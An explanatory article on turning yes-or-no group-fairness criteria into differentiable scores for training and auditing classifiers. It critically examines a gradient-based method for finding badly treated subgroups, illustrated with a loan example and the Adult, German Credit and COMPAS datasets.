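# Differentiable scores for group fairness: turning yes-or-no criteria into quantities that can be optimised

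## Fairness criteria as yes-or-no conditions, and why an optimiser cannot use them

Group-fairness criteria are conditions on how a decision rule treats groups of people, such as men and women or different ethnic groups. Researchers apply them to machine learning models that approve loans, shortlist job applicants or rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Each criterion compares the rates at which groups receive the decision their members want, and a model either meets the criterion or fails it. Most models are trained through many small adjustments that improve some quantity, and a yes-or-no result doesn't indicate which adjustments would bring a model closer to meeting the criterion. Researchers therefore replace the criteria with smooth scores. However, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a model can have a perfect smooth score and still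 treat two groups very differently.

### A classifier and eight applicants

A classifier is a model that computes a real number f(x) from a person's features x and decides favourably if the number exceeds a threshold. A favourable decision is the outcome the person wants, such as an approved loan. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) subtract the threshold from the output, which moves the threshold to 0 without changing any decision. The decision is then H(f(x)), where the step function H equals 1 for any number above 0 and 0 otherwise.

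Eight people apply to a bank for a loan, four from group A and four from group B. The last column records whether each applicant would repay, which the bank does not know when it decides.

| Applicant | Output f(x) | Decision | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | approve | yes |
| A2 | 0.5 | approve | yes |
| A3 | 0.5 | approve | no |
| A4 | −1.5 | reject | no |
| B1 | −0.5 | reject | no |
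| B2 | −0.5 | reject | no |
| B3 | −0.5 | reject | no |
| B4 | 1.5 | approve | yes |

### The criteria

Demographic parity is the condition that both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

P(f(x) > 0 | A) = P(f(x) > 0 | B)

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of group A that the classifier approves. The bank fails this condition because its approval rates are 3/4 and 1/4. Lohaus and colleagues give the example of a college that wants a diverse intake.

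A lender might object that the groups repay at different rates, and that equal approval is then the wrong target. Equal opportunity meets the objection by comparing only people whose true outcome y is positive, here those who would repay:

P(f(x) > 0 | y = 1, A) = P(f(x) > 0 | y = 1, B)

The bank passes. It approves both of the good borrowers in group A and the only one in group B. Equalised odds keeps this equality and adds a matching one for people whose true outcome is negative:

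P(f(x) > 0 | y = 0, A) = P(f(x) > 0 | y = 0, B)

The bank fails again here because it approves one of the two bad borrowers in group A and none of the three in group B. Khatti and colleagues call the general idea behind equalised odds "separation", which means that once the true outcome is known, the group should give no further information about the prediction.

Each of these criteria is either met or not met, regardless of the size of the gap. Demographic parity fails when the approval rates are 3/4 and 1/4, and it would also fail if they were 0.500 and 0.501. In a finite sample, the group sizes alone can make exact equality impractical. If group B had five members, its rate would be a multiple of 1/5 and group A's a multiple of 1/4, so the two could be equal only if the bank approved everybody or nobody. Lohaus and colleagues therefore consider exact parity too strict in practice and allow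 a tolerance.

US employment guidance has a tolerance built in. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal anti-discrimination law against employers, adopted guidelines on hiring tests jointly with three other federal bodies. Their four-fifths rule, set out in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. Federal agencies generally treat a rate below four fifths of the highest one as evidence of "adverse impact". Khatti and colleagues write the rule for two groups as a pair of inequalities. With r_A and r_B for the two rates of favourable decisions, these are:

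0.8 × r_A ≤ r_B  and  0.8 × r_B ≤ r_A

The group with the higher rate always satisfies its own inequality, so the two inequalities together require only that the lower rate divided by the higher be at least 0.8. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, state the rule in one direction only, comparing the minority's rate with the majority's. Their version would pass a classifier however much it favoured the minority, whereas the EEOC's would fail it if the majority's rate were less than 0.8 times the minority's.

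The bank's ratio is 1/3, so it fails. With only four people in each group, the rule is as strict as exact parity, because the closest unequal rates are 3/4 and 1, and their ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths. Under the EEOC's guidance, a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a difference smaller than a fifth may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. This makes the guidance more flexible than the formula that machine learning papers take from it. Adverse impact also does not settle whether an employer broke the law, because the employer can still defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.

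The rule's legal footing has weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent and push employers towards race-based decisions. The EEOC then planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The rescission would leave in place the statute under which applicants can sue over unequal effects, and it would not change how the ratio test is calculated.

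### From a condition to a number

Any equality between two rates becomes a number by subtraction. The parity gap is

G = r_A − r_B

and the bank's is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The same subtraction among people who would repay gives an equal-opportunity gap of 0. A criterion with some tolerance then reads |G| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest gap that the designer will accept.

Comparing rates by their ratio instead of their difference can rank models differently. Suppose one employer hires 2% of group A and 1% of group B, while another hires 90% and 75%. The differences are 0.01 and 0.15, so only the first employer meets a limit of 0.05 on the difference. The ratios are 0.50 and 0.83, so only the second meets the four-fifths rule. For rare decisions, such as a job offer with hundreds of applicants, the ratio is much stricter, but it is also unstable because a few hires can change it a lot. It is undefined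 if nobody is hired. The pair of inequalities avoids the division. For example, 0.8 × r_A − r_B ≤ 0 limits a weighted difference of rates, which an optimiser can treat in the same way as the parity gap.

The gap G is positive when the classifier favours group A and negative when it favours group B, so simply minimising it would not make the classifier fair. Its lowest value, −1, occurs when the classifier approves all of group B and none of group A. Training methods usually limit the absolute value, which is the same as imposing both G ≤ ε and −G ≤ ε. The absolute value does not show which group is worse off, and it has a corner at zero, where the model is fair and the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Squaring the gap removes the corner, but the slope then shrinks as the gap closes. Lohaus and colleagues instead train with a signed score and vary its weight until the model favours neither group.

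Equalised odds needs more care, since it consists of two equalities and so produces two gaps. Write G₁ for the gap among people with a positive true outcome and G₀ for the gap among the rest. To report one number, an analyst can take the larger of |G₁| and |G₀|, their sum or their average. Each of these is zero only when both gaps are zero, so they agree about perfect fairness. They part company everywhere else:

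| Gaps (G₁, G₀) | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The bank: 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sum and the average can be the same for one large gap as for two moderate ones, and a limit of 0.1 on the average allows a gap of 0.2 for one kind of applicant. The maximum does not change as the smaller gap grows, until that gap becomes the larger one. Adding the gaps with their signs would be worse than any of these, because 0.2 and −0.2 sum to zero. A reader therefore cannot properly interpret a reported "equalised-odds gap" of 0.1 without knowing how its author combined the two parts. A designer can also limit each gap separately, and Khatti and colleagues built their training method to take several fairness constraints at once.

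### Why the gap has no usable slope

The parity gap is hard to optimise because of how it changes when the model changes, even though it is a real number and smaller absolute values are better.

Most training uses gradient descent. The model has adjustable parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network, and a loss L(w) that measures its errors on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes very slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many times. If all the slopes are zero, the parameters stay where they are.

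Now write the approval rate of group A as a function of the parameters:

r_A(w) = (1/n_A) × Σ H(f_w(xᵢ)), summed over the n_A members of group A

By the chain rule, each person contributes H′(f_w(xᵢ)) × ∂f_w(xᵢ)/∂w to the slope. The first factor is the slope of the step function, which is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at the threshold itself. The second factor measures how strongly a parameter moves that person's output. Even if it is large, the product is zero unless the person's output is exactly 0. The slopes of group B's rate and of the gap behave the same way.

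If the output for the bank's applicant B1 rises from −0.5 to −0.4, or even to −0.01, no decision changes and the gap stays at 0.5. At 0.01 the bank approves B1, the approval rate in group B doubles to 1/2, and the gap drops abruptly to 0.25. Because the gap is constant before the drop, it does not indicate that raising B1's output would reduce it.

A parameter usually moves many outputs together. The simplest is an intercept, a constant b that the model adds to every output:

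| Value of b | Rate in A | Rate in B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above −1.5, up to −0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| above −0.5, up to 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| above 0.5, up to 1.5 | 3/4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| above 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is a step function of b, so a search that starts at b = 0 finds a slope of zero and stops, with the gap still at 0.5. The gap changes sign by jumping from one step to the next, without passing through zero. Parity holds only at values of b where the bank rejects everyone or approves everyone.

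More data makes the steps narrower and lower, but each one remains flat. In a large population with outputs spread continuously, however, the true approval rate changes smoothly. Its slope depends on how many people lie near the threshold and how fast a parameter moves them across it. Differentiating a sample person by person loses this information, because each person's decision is flat almost everywhere. A surrogate, which is a function with usable slopes that replaces the step function, recovers some of it by letting people near the threshold count in part.

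Machine learning has long dealt with the same difficulty in optimising accuracy. The share of wrong decisions also changes in steps, so training minimises a smoother loss instead. Common losses, suitably scaled, are never lower than the error they replace, so a low average loss guarantees few mistakes. Replacing each group's approval rate with an upper bound gives no such guarantee for the parity gap, because the gap is a difference between two rates. The upper bounds can be equal while the true rates are far apart.

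### Penalties, constraints and local optima

A designer can bring a fairness score into training in two ways. A penalty adds a multiple of the score to the loss:

minimise L(w) + λ × |G(w)|

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap. With the raw gap in the formula, though, the second term has a slope of zero, and gradient descent takes the same steps with λ = 1,000 as with λ = 0. A constraint instead forbids the score to exceed a limit:

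minimise L(w) subject to |G(w)| ≤ ε

Gradient-based algorithms for constrained problems use the slope of the constraint to bring a model back within the limit, so they cannot use the raw gap either. Once a surrogate replaces the raw gap, both penalties and constraints work, and the choice between them is practical. A penalty is easy to add to existing software, but the designer learns what gap a given λ produces only after training. Khatti and colleagues prefer constraints, arguing that tuning λ is resource-intensive and may still leave the model unfair, whereas ε sets the tolerance directly.

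A model that meets a fairness limit on its training data may not meet it among the people it is later used on. Xue and colleagues analysed smooth constraints that bind, meaning that the loss could fall further if the limit were looser. They proved that a model trained under such a constraint satisfies it in the wider population with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows. Training pushes the model up to the limit, and because of sampling error, its result in the population falls on either side of that limit about equally often. The typical overshoot shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Their remedy is a stricter constraint, calibrated so that the model meets the original limit with a probability the user chooses. This sampling error is separate from the error that a surrogate introduces, and a model can have both.

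Even with good slopes, gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though a distant one may be better. Convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, avoid this problem because any local optimum is also the best solution overall. The parity gap is not convex, and Lohaus and colleagues name this as the main difficulty in solving the constrained problem. The staircase is an extreme case, since every point in the interior of a step is a local optimum because no small change alters the gap.

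### Smoothing decisions or smoothing membership

Training is one of two uses for a fairness score. The other is an audit, a search for unfair treatment by a model that is already trained and stays fixed. One formula covers both. Let dᵢ be 1 if person i receives a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and let mᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise. The group's rate of favourable decisions is

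Σ mᵢdᵢ / Σ mᵢ

In training, the memberships mᵢ are given, and the decisions dᵢ change with the classifier's parameters. The step function is inside dᵢ, so a surrogate replaces the yes-or-no decision with a number that rises gradually with the model's output. But a bank cannot partly approve a loan, and the smoothed rates need not match the rates of any real decisions. The surrogate gap is the difference between the parity gap and the surrogate's value for it.

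In an audit, the decisions dᵢ are known but the group is not. The auditor wants to find the people the model treats worst, and identifying them may take more than a single attribute such as sex or ethnicity. The eight applicants can be split into a group and everybody else in 254 ways. The most extreme split separates the four rejected applicants from the four approved ones, which is useless because it only restates the decisions. A sensible audit considers groups defined by a rule about people's features, such as women under 30 in a certain region. Even 20 yes-or-no features give about 3.5 billion such rules, since each feature can be required, excluded or ignored.

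Gradients would help search such a large space, but a small change to the rule usually moves nobody into or out of the group, so the slope is again zero. This time the step function is inside mᵢ, so the auditor smooths membership by giving each person a probability of belonging to the group. The model's decisions stay unchanged. The auditor needs access only to those decisions and to the features that describe people, not to the model's internals.

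Another difference is that training minimises the gap between known groups, while an audit maximises it over possible groups. A poor local optimum is therefore harder to detect in an audit. If training stops at one, the designer can still compute the model's actual parity gap and see that it is too large. An auditor cannot tell whether a low final score means that the model treats everyone alike or that the search settled on the wrong group.

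## Finding the group a model treats worst by gradient ascent

An auditor who replaces yes-or-no group membership with a probability can search for badly treated groups using the same tools that train a classifier. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete audit on this idea. The auditor supplies a fixed model, a set of people and a list of attributes that may define a group. The search returns one group that the model treats badly, with a short rule that describes its members. As in hypothesis testing, Bajaj and colleagues assume that the model is fair and look for the most extreme evidence against that assumption.

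### The score and its slope

The discrimination score of a group S is the favourable rate of everyone outside the group minus the rate inside it:

D(S) = P(favourable | outside S) − P(favourable | S)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that members of S receive favourable decisions less often than everyone else. In the loan example, group B scores 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 and group A scores −0.5.

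To search over groups, Bajaj and colleagues give each person i a soft membership pᵢ, the probability that the person belongs to S:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·xᵢ))

Here xᵢ lists the person's attributes, θ contains one adjustable weight per attribute, and θ·xᵢ is the weighted sum of the attributes. A sum of 0 gives a membership of 0.5, and larger sums give a membership closer to 1. This is the formula of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, without the usual constant term.

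Any choice of weights now generates random groups, and the search maximises their average score, the expected discrimination score. With dᵢ = 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, Bajaj and colleagues compute it as a difference between two ratios of sums:

E(θ) = Σ(1 − pᵢ)dᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ) − Σpᵢdᵢ / Σpᵢ

Every person counts partly inside the group and partly outside it. Suppose each of the bank's four applicants in group B has a membership of 0.8 and each of the four in group A has 0.2. The memberships add up to 4, and those of the four approved applicants add up to 1.4, so the approval rate is 1.4/4 = 0.35 inside the group and 2.6/4 = 0.65 outside it. The expected score is the difference between the two rates, 0.30. If the membership of B1, whom the bank rejected, rises from 0.8 to 0.85, the score rises to about 0.31, even though nobody has crossed a threshold.

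Write r_in and r_out for the two rates in the formula. The slope of the expected score with respect to one person's membership is then:

- for a rejected person, r_out / Σ(1 − pⱼ) + r_in / Σpⱼ
- for an approved person, −(1 − r_out) / Σ(1 − pⱼ) − (1 − r_in) / Σpⱼ

The slope is never negative for a rejected person and never positive for an approved one. Gradient ascent therefore changes the weights to raise membership for rejected people and lower it for approved people, as far as a weighted sum of attributes can separate them. In effect, the search trains a logistic classifier to predict the audited model's rejections.

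Bajaj and colleagues add limits on the expected size of the group. For n people, they require α ≤ Σpᵢ/n ≤ β, which excludes groups too small or too large to be of interest. Their example is a bank whose fairness policy is violated only if a lending model discriminates against at least 20% of its clients. They also want a short rule, so they add a penalty C(k, θ), the average absolute value of all the weights except the k largest. The full problem is:

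maximise E(θ) − λ × C(k, θ) subject to α ≤ Σpᵢ/n ≤ β

A more familiar penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, would also shrink the k weights that the auditor wants to keep. After 2,500 gradient steps, Bajaj and colleagues keep the k weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. The group is then everyone whose membership is at least 0.5.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

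The score above measures departures from demographic parity. Bajaj and colleagues explain that the same recipe works for other criteria: turn the criterion into a discrimination score, take its expectation over the random groups, and maximise that instead. They call the derivation straightforward and skip it. For equal opportunity, let yᵢ be 1 if person i's true outcome is positive and 0 otherwise. The expected score becomes:

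E_EO(θ) = Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢdᵢ / Σ(1 − pᵢ)yᵢ − Σpᵢyᵢdᵢ / Σpᵢyᵢ

Multiplying by yᵢ removes everyone whose true outcome is negative from the score. In the loan example, this score is zero for all memberships strictly between 0 and 1, because the bank approves all three applicants who would repay. Replacing yᵢ with 1 − yᵢ gives the matching score for people with negative outcomes, and equalised odds requires both scores. Scores with opposite signs cancel when added, so running two searches and reporting both results is safer.

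The formulas are easy to write down, but estimating the equal-opportunity rate reliably takes more data because it depends only on group members with positive outcomes. The size limits count everybody, so a group of 500 people might contain only four who would repay, and changing one of their decisions would change the group's rate by 25 percentage points. The auditor should therefore also put a lower limit on Σpᵢyᵢ.

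The true outcomes may also be missing; a lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the auditor knows the outcomes only of people whom the audited model approved, every dᵢ in the formula is 1 and the score is zero for every group. Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. Researchers often study data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were rated by COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, point out that the outcome in these data is a new arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. A model could therefore satisfy equal opportunity on these records without satisfying it for actual reoffending.

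### Why the expected score is only approximately an average

The formula for E(θ) divides one average by another, which Bajaj and colleagues justify by treating the numerator and denominator of each rate as independent. The two are actually dependent, because both contain the same membership variables. If an approved person joins the group, the number of approvals and the number of members both rise by one.

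Even if the numerator and denominator were independent, the average of their ratio would be the average numerator times the average of one over the denominator, which generally differs from the ratio of their averages. For example, if a group has one or three members with equal probability, its average size is 2, and one over the average size is 0.5. But the average of one over the size is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67.

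A case with two people shows how large the error can be. The model rejects one person, whose membership is 0.9, and approves the other, whose membership is 0.1. The formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. If chance decides each membership separately, the possible groups are:

| Group | Probability | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected person only | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| Approved person only | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | −1 |
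| Both | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | undefined, nobody outside |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | undefined, nobody inside |

Among the groups that have a score, the mean is (0.81 − 0.01)/0.82 = 0.80/0.82, or 0.976. The formula is too low by 0.176.

The error shrinks quickly as the number of people grows. With 100 copies of each person the formula still gives 0.80, while the exact mean is about 0.801. In a large population the group's size and its number of approvals both stay close to their averages, so the ratio stays close to the ratio of the averages. To a first approximation, the exact mean rate inside the group exceeds the formula's rate by:

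Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(r_in − dᵢ) / (Σpᵢ)²

The numerator grows at most in proportion to the number of people, while the denominator grows with the square of that number. For 1,000 people, the error in the rate inside the group is at most about 0.0006 if the expected group size is at least 450, and at most 0.0025 if it is 100. Memberships close to 0 or 1 reduce the error further because they make the group's composition less random. The smallest dataset that Bajaj and colleagues used has 1,000 people, so the mistake in the derivation barely affects their results.

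### From probabilities to actual people

Converting the memberships into a definite group can cause a worse problem. If everyone has a membership of 0.49, the expected size is 49% of the population, which satisfies limits of 45% and 55%. But the 0.5 cut-off returns an empty group, which has no discrimination score. This can happen when the data contain one column for "male" and another for "female", and everyone has a 1 in exactly one of them. A weight of −0.04 on both columns then gives everyone a membership of 0.49.

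Nothing steers the search towards that solution, because its expected score is zero, but less extreme versions could well occur. If 30% of people have a membership of 0.9 and the rest have 0.3, the expected size is 48%, but the cut-off returns a group of only 30%. The missing constant term also means that anyone whose k key attributes all equal zero has a membership of exactly 0.5 and joins the group, whatever the weights are. That could be a lot of people if yes-or-no attributes are coded as 1 and 0.

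Using a cut-off instead of probabilities can also change the score, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed for lending audits in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. US lenders generally cannot require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, so an auditor has to estimate it from information such as surname and address. In one example, a lender approves all 100 residents of a rich neighbourhood and rejects all 100 residents of a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates between the groups is 0.40. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group also gives 0.40, but assigning everyone to their likelier group gives 1.00.

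Chen and colleagues consider the cut-off a mistake, because people have a race whether or not the auditor knows it. In a search for an unknown group, however, the cut-off defines who belongs to the group. The group's correct score would then be 1.00, and the score of 0.40 would only have helped to find the group. An auditor should therefore report the score of the actual group, calculated from actual decisions, as Bajaj and colleagues do.

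Memberships can be converted to yes-or-no values without lowering the score, using a method that Karalias and Loukas (2020) developed in *Erdős Goes Neural* for problems such as choosing a set of nodes in a network. When sets are drawn at random, at least one possible set has a cost no higher than the average. To find one, they go through the nodes in order of decreasing probability and include or exclude each, whichever gives the lower average cost over the nodes still undecided. The average therefore never rises.

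However, this procedure gives a useless result for the discrimination score. Adding a rejected person to the group never lowers the score, and adding an approved person never raises it. The procedure would therefore include every rejected person and exclude every approved person, regardless of any rule about attributes. Size limits would complicate this, but Karalias and Loukas note that their procedure can guarantee either a good objective value or the size limit, not both. A simpler repair is to keep the ranking of people by membership and move the cut-off. The auditor computes the actual score at every cut-off that gives a permitted size and keeps the best one. The group still follows a weighted sum of attributes, and the new cut-off takes the place of the missing constant.

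Setting the smaller weights to zero can also move people in or out of the group. If someone's key attributes contribute −0.1 to the weighted sum and their minor attributes contribute 0.3, their membership falls from 0.55 to 0.475 when the minor weights are removed, and they drop out. If many people move, the score can rise or fall and the group can end up outside the size limits. Bajaj and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout and found that the average minor weight was close to zero on all their datasets. However, one of these datasets has 100 attributes, and with k = 5 an average of 0.01 allows the 95 minor weights to total 0.95. Even a tiny weight can have a large effect if the attribute is an amount in dollars and the auditor has not rescaled it. Refitting the k remaining weights would be an easy precaution.

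Even five weights are hard to explain to somebody without training in statistics, so Bajaj and colleagues train a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about single attributes, to separate the group from everyone else. The full tree may be very deep, because a weighted sum gives a slanted boundary, which a tree can follow only in many small steps. They prune branches that add little accuracy for their size, pruning harder until the group the tree describes would break the size limits, and keep the last tree before that point. The stopping rule doesn't depend on the discrimination score, so the score could fall a lot, although it fell only slightly in their experiments.

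A newer method avoids both the weighted sum and the tree. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, define membership by a range for each attribute, such as an age between 36 and 63. For an attribute value x and a range from a to b, the soft condition is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − a)/t) + e^(−(b − x)/t))

The temperature t controls how gradual the condition is. At t = 4, a 40-year-old satisfies the age condition to degree 0.73 and a 35-year-old to degree 0.44. At t = 0.1, the values are almost exactly 1 and 0. A weighted harmonic mean combines the conditions, and it is close to zero if any condition with a substantial weight is close to zero. Xu and Vreeken start with a high temperature, which provides useful slopes, and gradually lower it. By the end, nearly all memberships are close to 0 or 1, so converting them into a definite group changes little. The ranges already form a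 readable rule.

### The experiments

Bajaj and colleagues tested their audit on three public datasets. Adult contains answers to a 1994 US census survey, and the audited model predicts whether each respondent earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit describes borrowers of a German bank, and the audited model predicts whether each borrower's credit risk is low. The third dataset covers the Broward County defendants. Here the audited decisions are the COMPAS ratings, and a low risk of reoffending is the favourable rating. In the main case studies, the search used k = 5 and was limited to groups containing 45% to 55% of the population.

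| Dataset | People | Group after pruning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | unmarried people | 0.40 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | includes people recorded as not male | 0.22 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | people with more than three prior offences, or aged 25 or younger | 0.45 |

On Adult, the model made the favourable prediction for 4% of unmarried people and 44% of married people. On German Credit, the model rated 67% of people recorded as not male as low-risk, compared with 87% of men who owned a home and had a short loan. Other men received a low-risk rating less often than these homeowners.

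Bajaj and colleagues compared their search with four alternatives:

- Enum, which they wrote themselves, tries every combination of values of up to k attributes.
- Themis, a tool for testing software, generates artificial people and looks for differences in how the software treats them.
- DDD looks for combinations of attribute values that are common in the data and checks each for discrimination.
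- FairDB looks for approximate rules that link attribute values to decisions.

Every method ran on ten resamples of each dataset, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original. The minimum group size was 10%, 25% or 45% of the population, k was 2, 4, 6 or 8, and each run had a limit of 5,000 seconds. The gradient search had the highest discrimination scores in most settings, with the decision-tree version slightly behind. The gradient search's running time hardly changed with k, while Enum's grew exponentially. On Adult, the alternatives ran out of time at the larger values of k.

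The speed advantage is convincing, but the higher scores are harder to interpret. Each alternative describes a group by one combination of values, such as unmarried people under 30. The gradient search uses a weighted sum, which can cover several such combinations at once, so it was choosing from a different and in some ways wider set of groups. When the methods ran out of time, Enum returned the best group it had found so far, but DDD and FairDB returned nothing. Themis, DDD and FairDB also had to sort continuous attributes such as age into three bins, which loses information.

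Two of the three groups are simple enough for a short exhaustive search. The Adult tree has a single split, on marriage, so testing one attribute at a time would have found the same group. In the COMPAS data, two conditions describe everyone outside the group, who all have at most three prior offences and are older than 25. A group and its complement have the same score with opposite signs, so a search over pairs of conditions that also recorded the lowest scores would have covered this group. With k = 2 on these data, Enum was faster than the gradient search.

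The datasets limit the conclusions further. Fabris and colleagues describe Adult's prediction task as contrived and warn that fairness results on it are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 income threshold. A prediction of high income also doesn't benefit the person it is made about.

The finding about sex in German Credit is unsound. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), which corrects the coding errors in the original data, reports that one attribute combines sex and marital status and uses the same code for single men and for women who are not single. Nobody can recover sex from that attribute, and the people recorded as "not male" probably include single men. The correction appeared three years before Bajaj and colleagues published their audit, and Fabris and colleagues found the same mistake in many other fairness studies.

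### What a local optimum proves

The expected score can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Bajaj and colleagues accept that some other group may score higher than the one they return. They argue that the returned group still serves their goal, because it proves that the model is at least as unfair as that group's score indicates.

The reply is arithmetically correct, because the highest score among all permitted groups cannot be lower than the score of any one of them. The score of the auditor's final group is therefore a lower bound on the highest score, provided that it comes from actual decisions and the group meets the size limits. The bound holds however the auditor found the group, so neither the flaw in the derivation nor the loss from pruning affects it. Repeating the search from different starting weights and keeping the best result can raise the bound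 but not lower it.

But the reply holds only for findings of unfairness, since a low score may mean that the search settled on the wrong group. The scores also cannot rank models. If the search returns 0.2 for one lender and 0.3 for another, the first lender may still be less fair. An auditor who wants an upper limit on unfairness needs an exact search. A wide search can also turn up high scores by chance, so the score is a lower bound for the people in the data but not necessarily for the wider population.

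The search also returns only one group, although a model may treat several badly. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026) applies similar soft rules to survival times and searches for groups one at a time, favouring new groups that differ from both the whole population and the groups already found. An auditor could extend the search for discrimination in the same way.

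The phrase "at least as unfair" is also accurate only if a difference in rates between the group and everyone else is unfair. That depends on which attributes may define a group.

### Which attributes may define a group

A lender might approve everyone with an income above a certain limit and reject everyone else. The group with incomes at or below the limit would then have a discrimination score of 1, the highest possible. But that score would show only the lender's rule, which may be reasonable.

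If the search could choose any set of people, it would return everyone the model rejected and score 1 on every model that accepts some people and rejects others, as in the most extreme split of the eight loan applicants. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that if any subgroup counts, every imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it misclassified. They conclude that one can demand parity only for subgroups that some limited family of rules can describe.

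Size limits lower the maximum score without solving this problem. If a model approves a share q of people and the group contains a share s, the maximum score is q/(1 − s) when the group is small enough to consist only of rejected people, and (1 − q)/s otherwise. On Adult, the rates of 4% and 44% imply that the model made the favourable prediction for a little under a quarter of people. A group containing 55% of people could therefore score at most about 0.5, and the reported 0.40 is about four fifths of that. The maximum varies between models, so a score of 0.40 does not mean the same thing for every model.

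Requiring the group to be defined by a weighted sum of a few attributes is a stronger restriction, but it does not help much if those attributes include the model's own inputs. Bajaj and colleagues define the task with a list of sensitive attributes that may be related to discrimination, but in their experiments they put every available attribute on the list. They say this loses no generality, but it changes what the score means. The search already behaves like a classifier that predicts rejections, so when every attribute is allowed, a high score may show only that the model's decisions are predictable from people's features. An accurate model that relies on relevant features would score high, while a model that decided by coin toss would score close to zero, apart from chance.

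The COMPAS result illustrates the problem. A search over all attributes found that COMPAS gives worse ratings to people who are young or have several prior offences, which largely repeats the tool's stated design. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, report from the tool's documentation that the general risk score combines the defendant's current age and age at first arrest with measures of criminal involvement, substance abuse, and work and education. They also found that COMPAS depends heavily on age and, as far as they could tell, less than expected on criminal history. Bajaj and colleagues call the search's finding solid evidence of unfairness, but a reader who thinks that a risk rating should reflect prior offences would see nothing wrong.

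Age is more debatable, because defendants cannot change it. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by the measure the news organisation ProPublica used to accuse COMPAS of racial bias. A gap between groups can therefore arise from an attribute many people would accept in a risk rating, and the discrimination score does not distinguish such gaps from others.

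Xu and Vreeken instead name two populations in advance, such as men and women, and look for a group of otherwise similar people within which the two have very different outcomes. They subtract a penalty from a group's score if other attributes still explain the outcomes inside it. In data on COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals, a conventional search found a group of younger patients without certain serious illnesses, who died less often than others but with little difference between men and women. Their method found a group of patients with diabetes in which men died much more often than women, although overall mortality was not high. An audit of lending decisions could use the same comparison to look for a gap between men and women with similar finances. Xu and Vreeken treat such groups as hypotheses to check, since attributes missing from the data could also explain a gap.

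A more direct remedy is to restrict the list to protected attributes, those on which the law or the auditor's own policy prohibits discrimination. In the framework of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor sees only these attributes and may not know that others exist. The search can then reproduce a lender's income rule only to the extent that income correlates with sex, race or another protected attribute. A high score would mean that people with certain protected attributes receive favourable decisions much less often than everyone else. The cause might still be a feature such as income, and the lender might still have a good justification, but the disparity would at least be of the kind that anti-discrimination rules address.

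The three case studies would give different results. In the COMPAS data, the condition about prior offences would disappear and the condition about age might remain. In German Credit, home ownership and loan length would drop out, and the mixed-up code for sex would be unusable. In Adult, a finding about unmarried people would concern a protected class under one lending law but not another. Chen and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects age and marital status, while the Fair Housing Act lists neither.

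Restricting the search to certain attributes works only if somebody has recorded them, and lenders often have no record of race. The restriction also removes much of the need for gradients. Gradient search is most useful with many attributes, when checking every rule would take too long. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion possible rules, but five give only 243, which a computer can check almost instantly.

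## Searching subgroups with guarantees: auditing games, exact solvers and tests for chance

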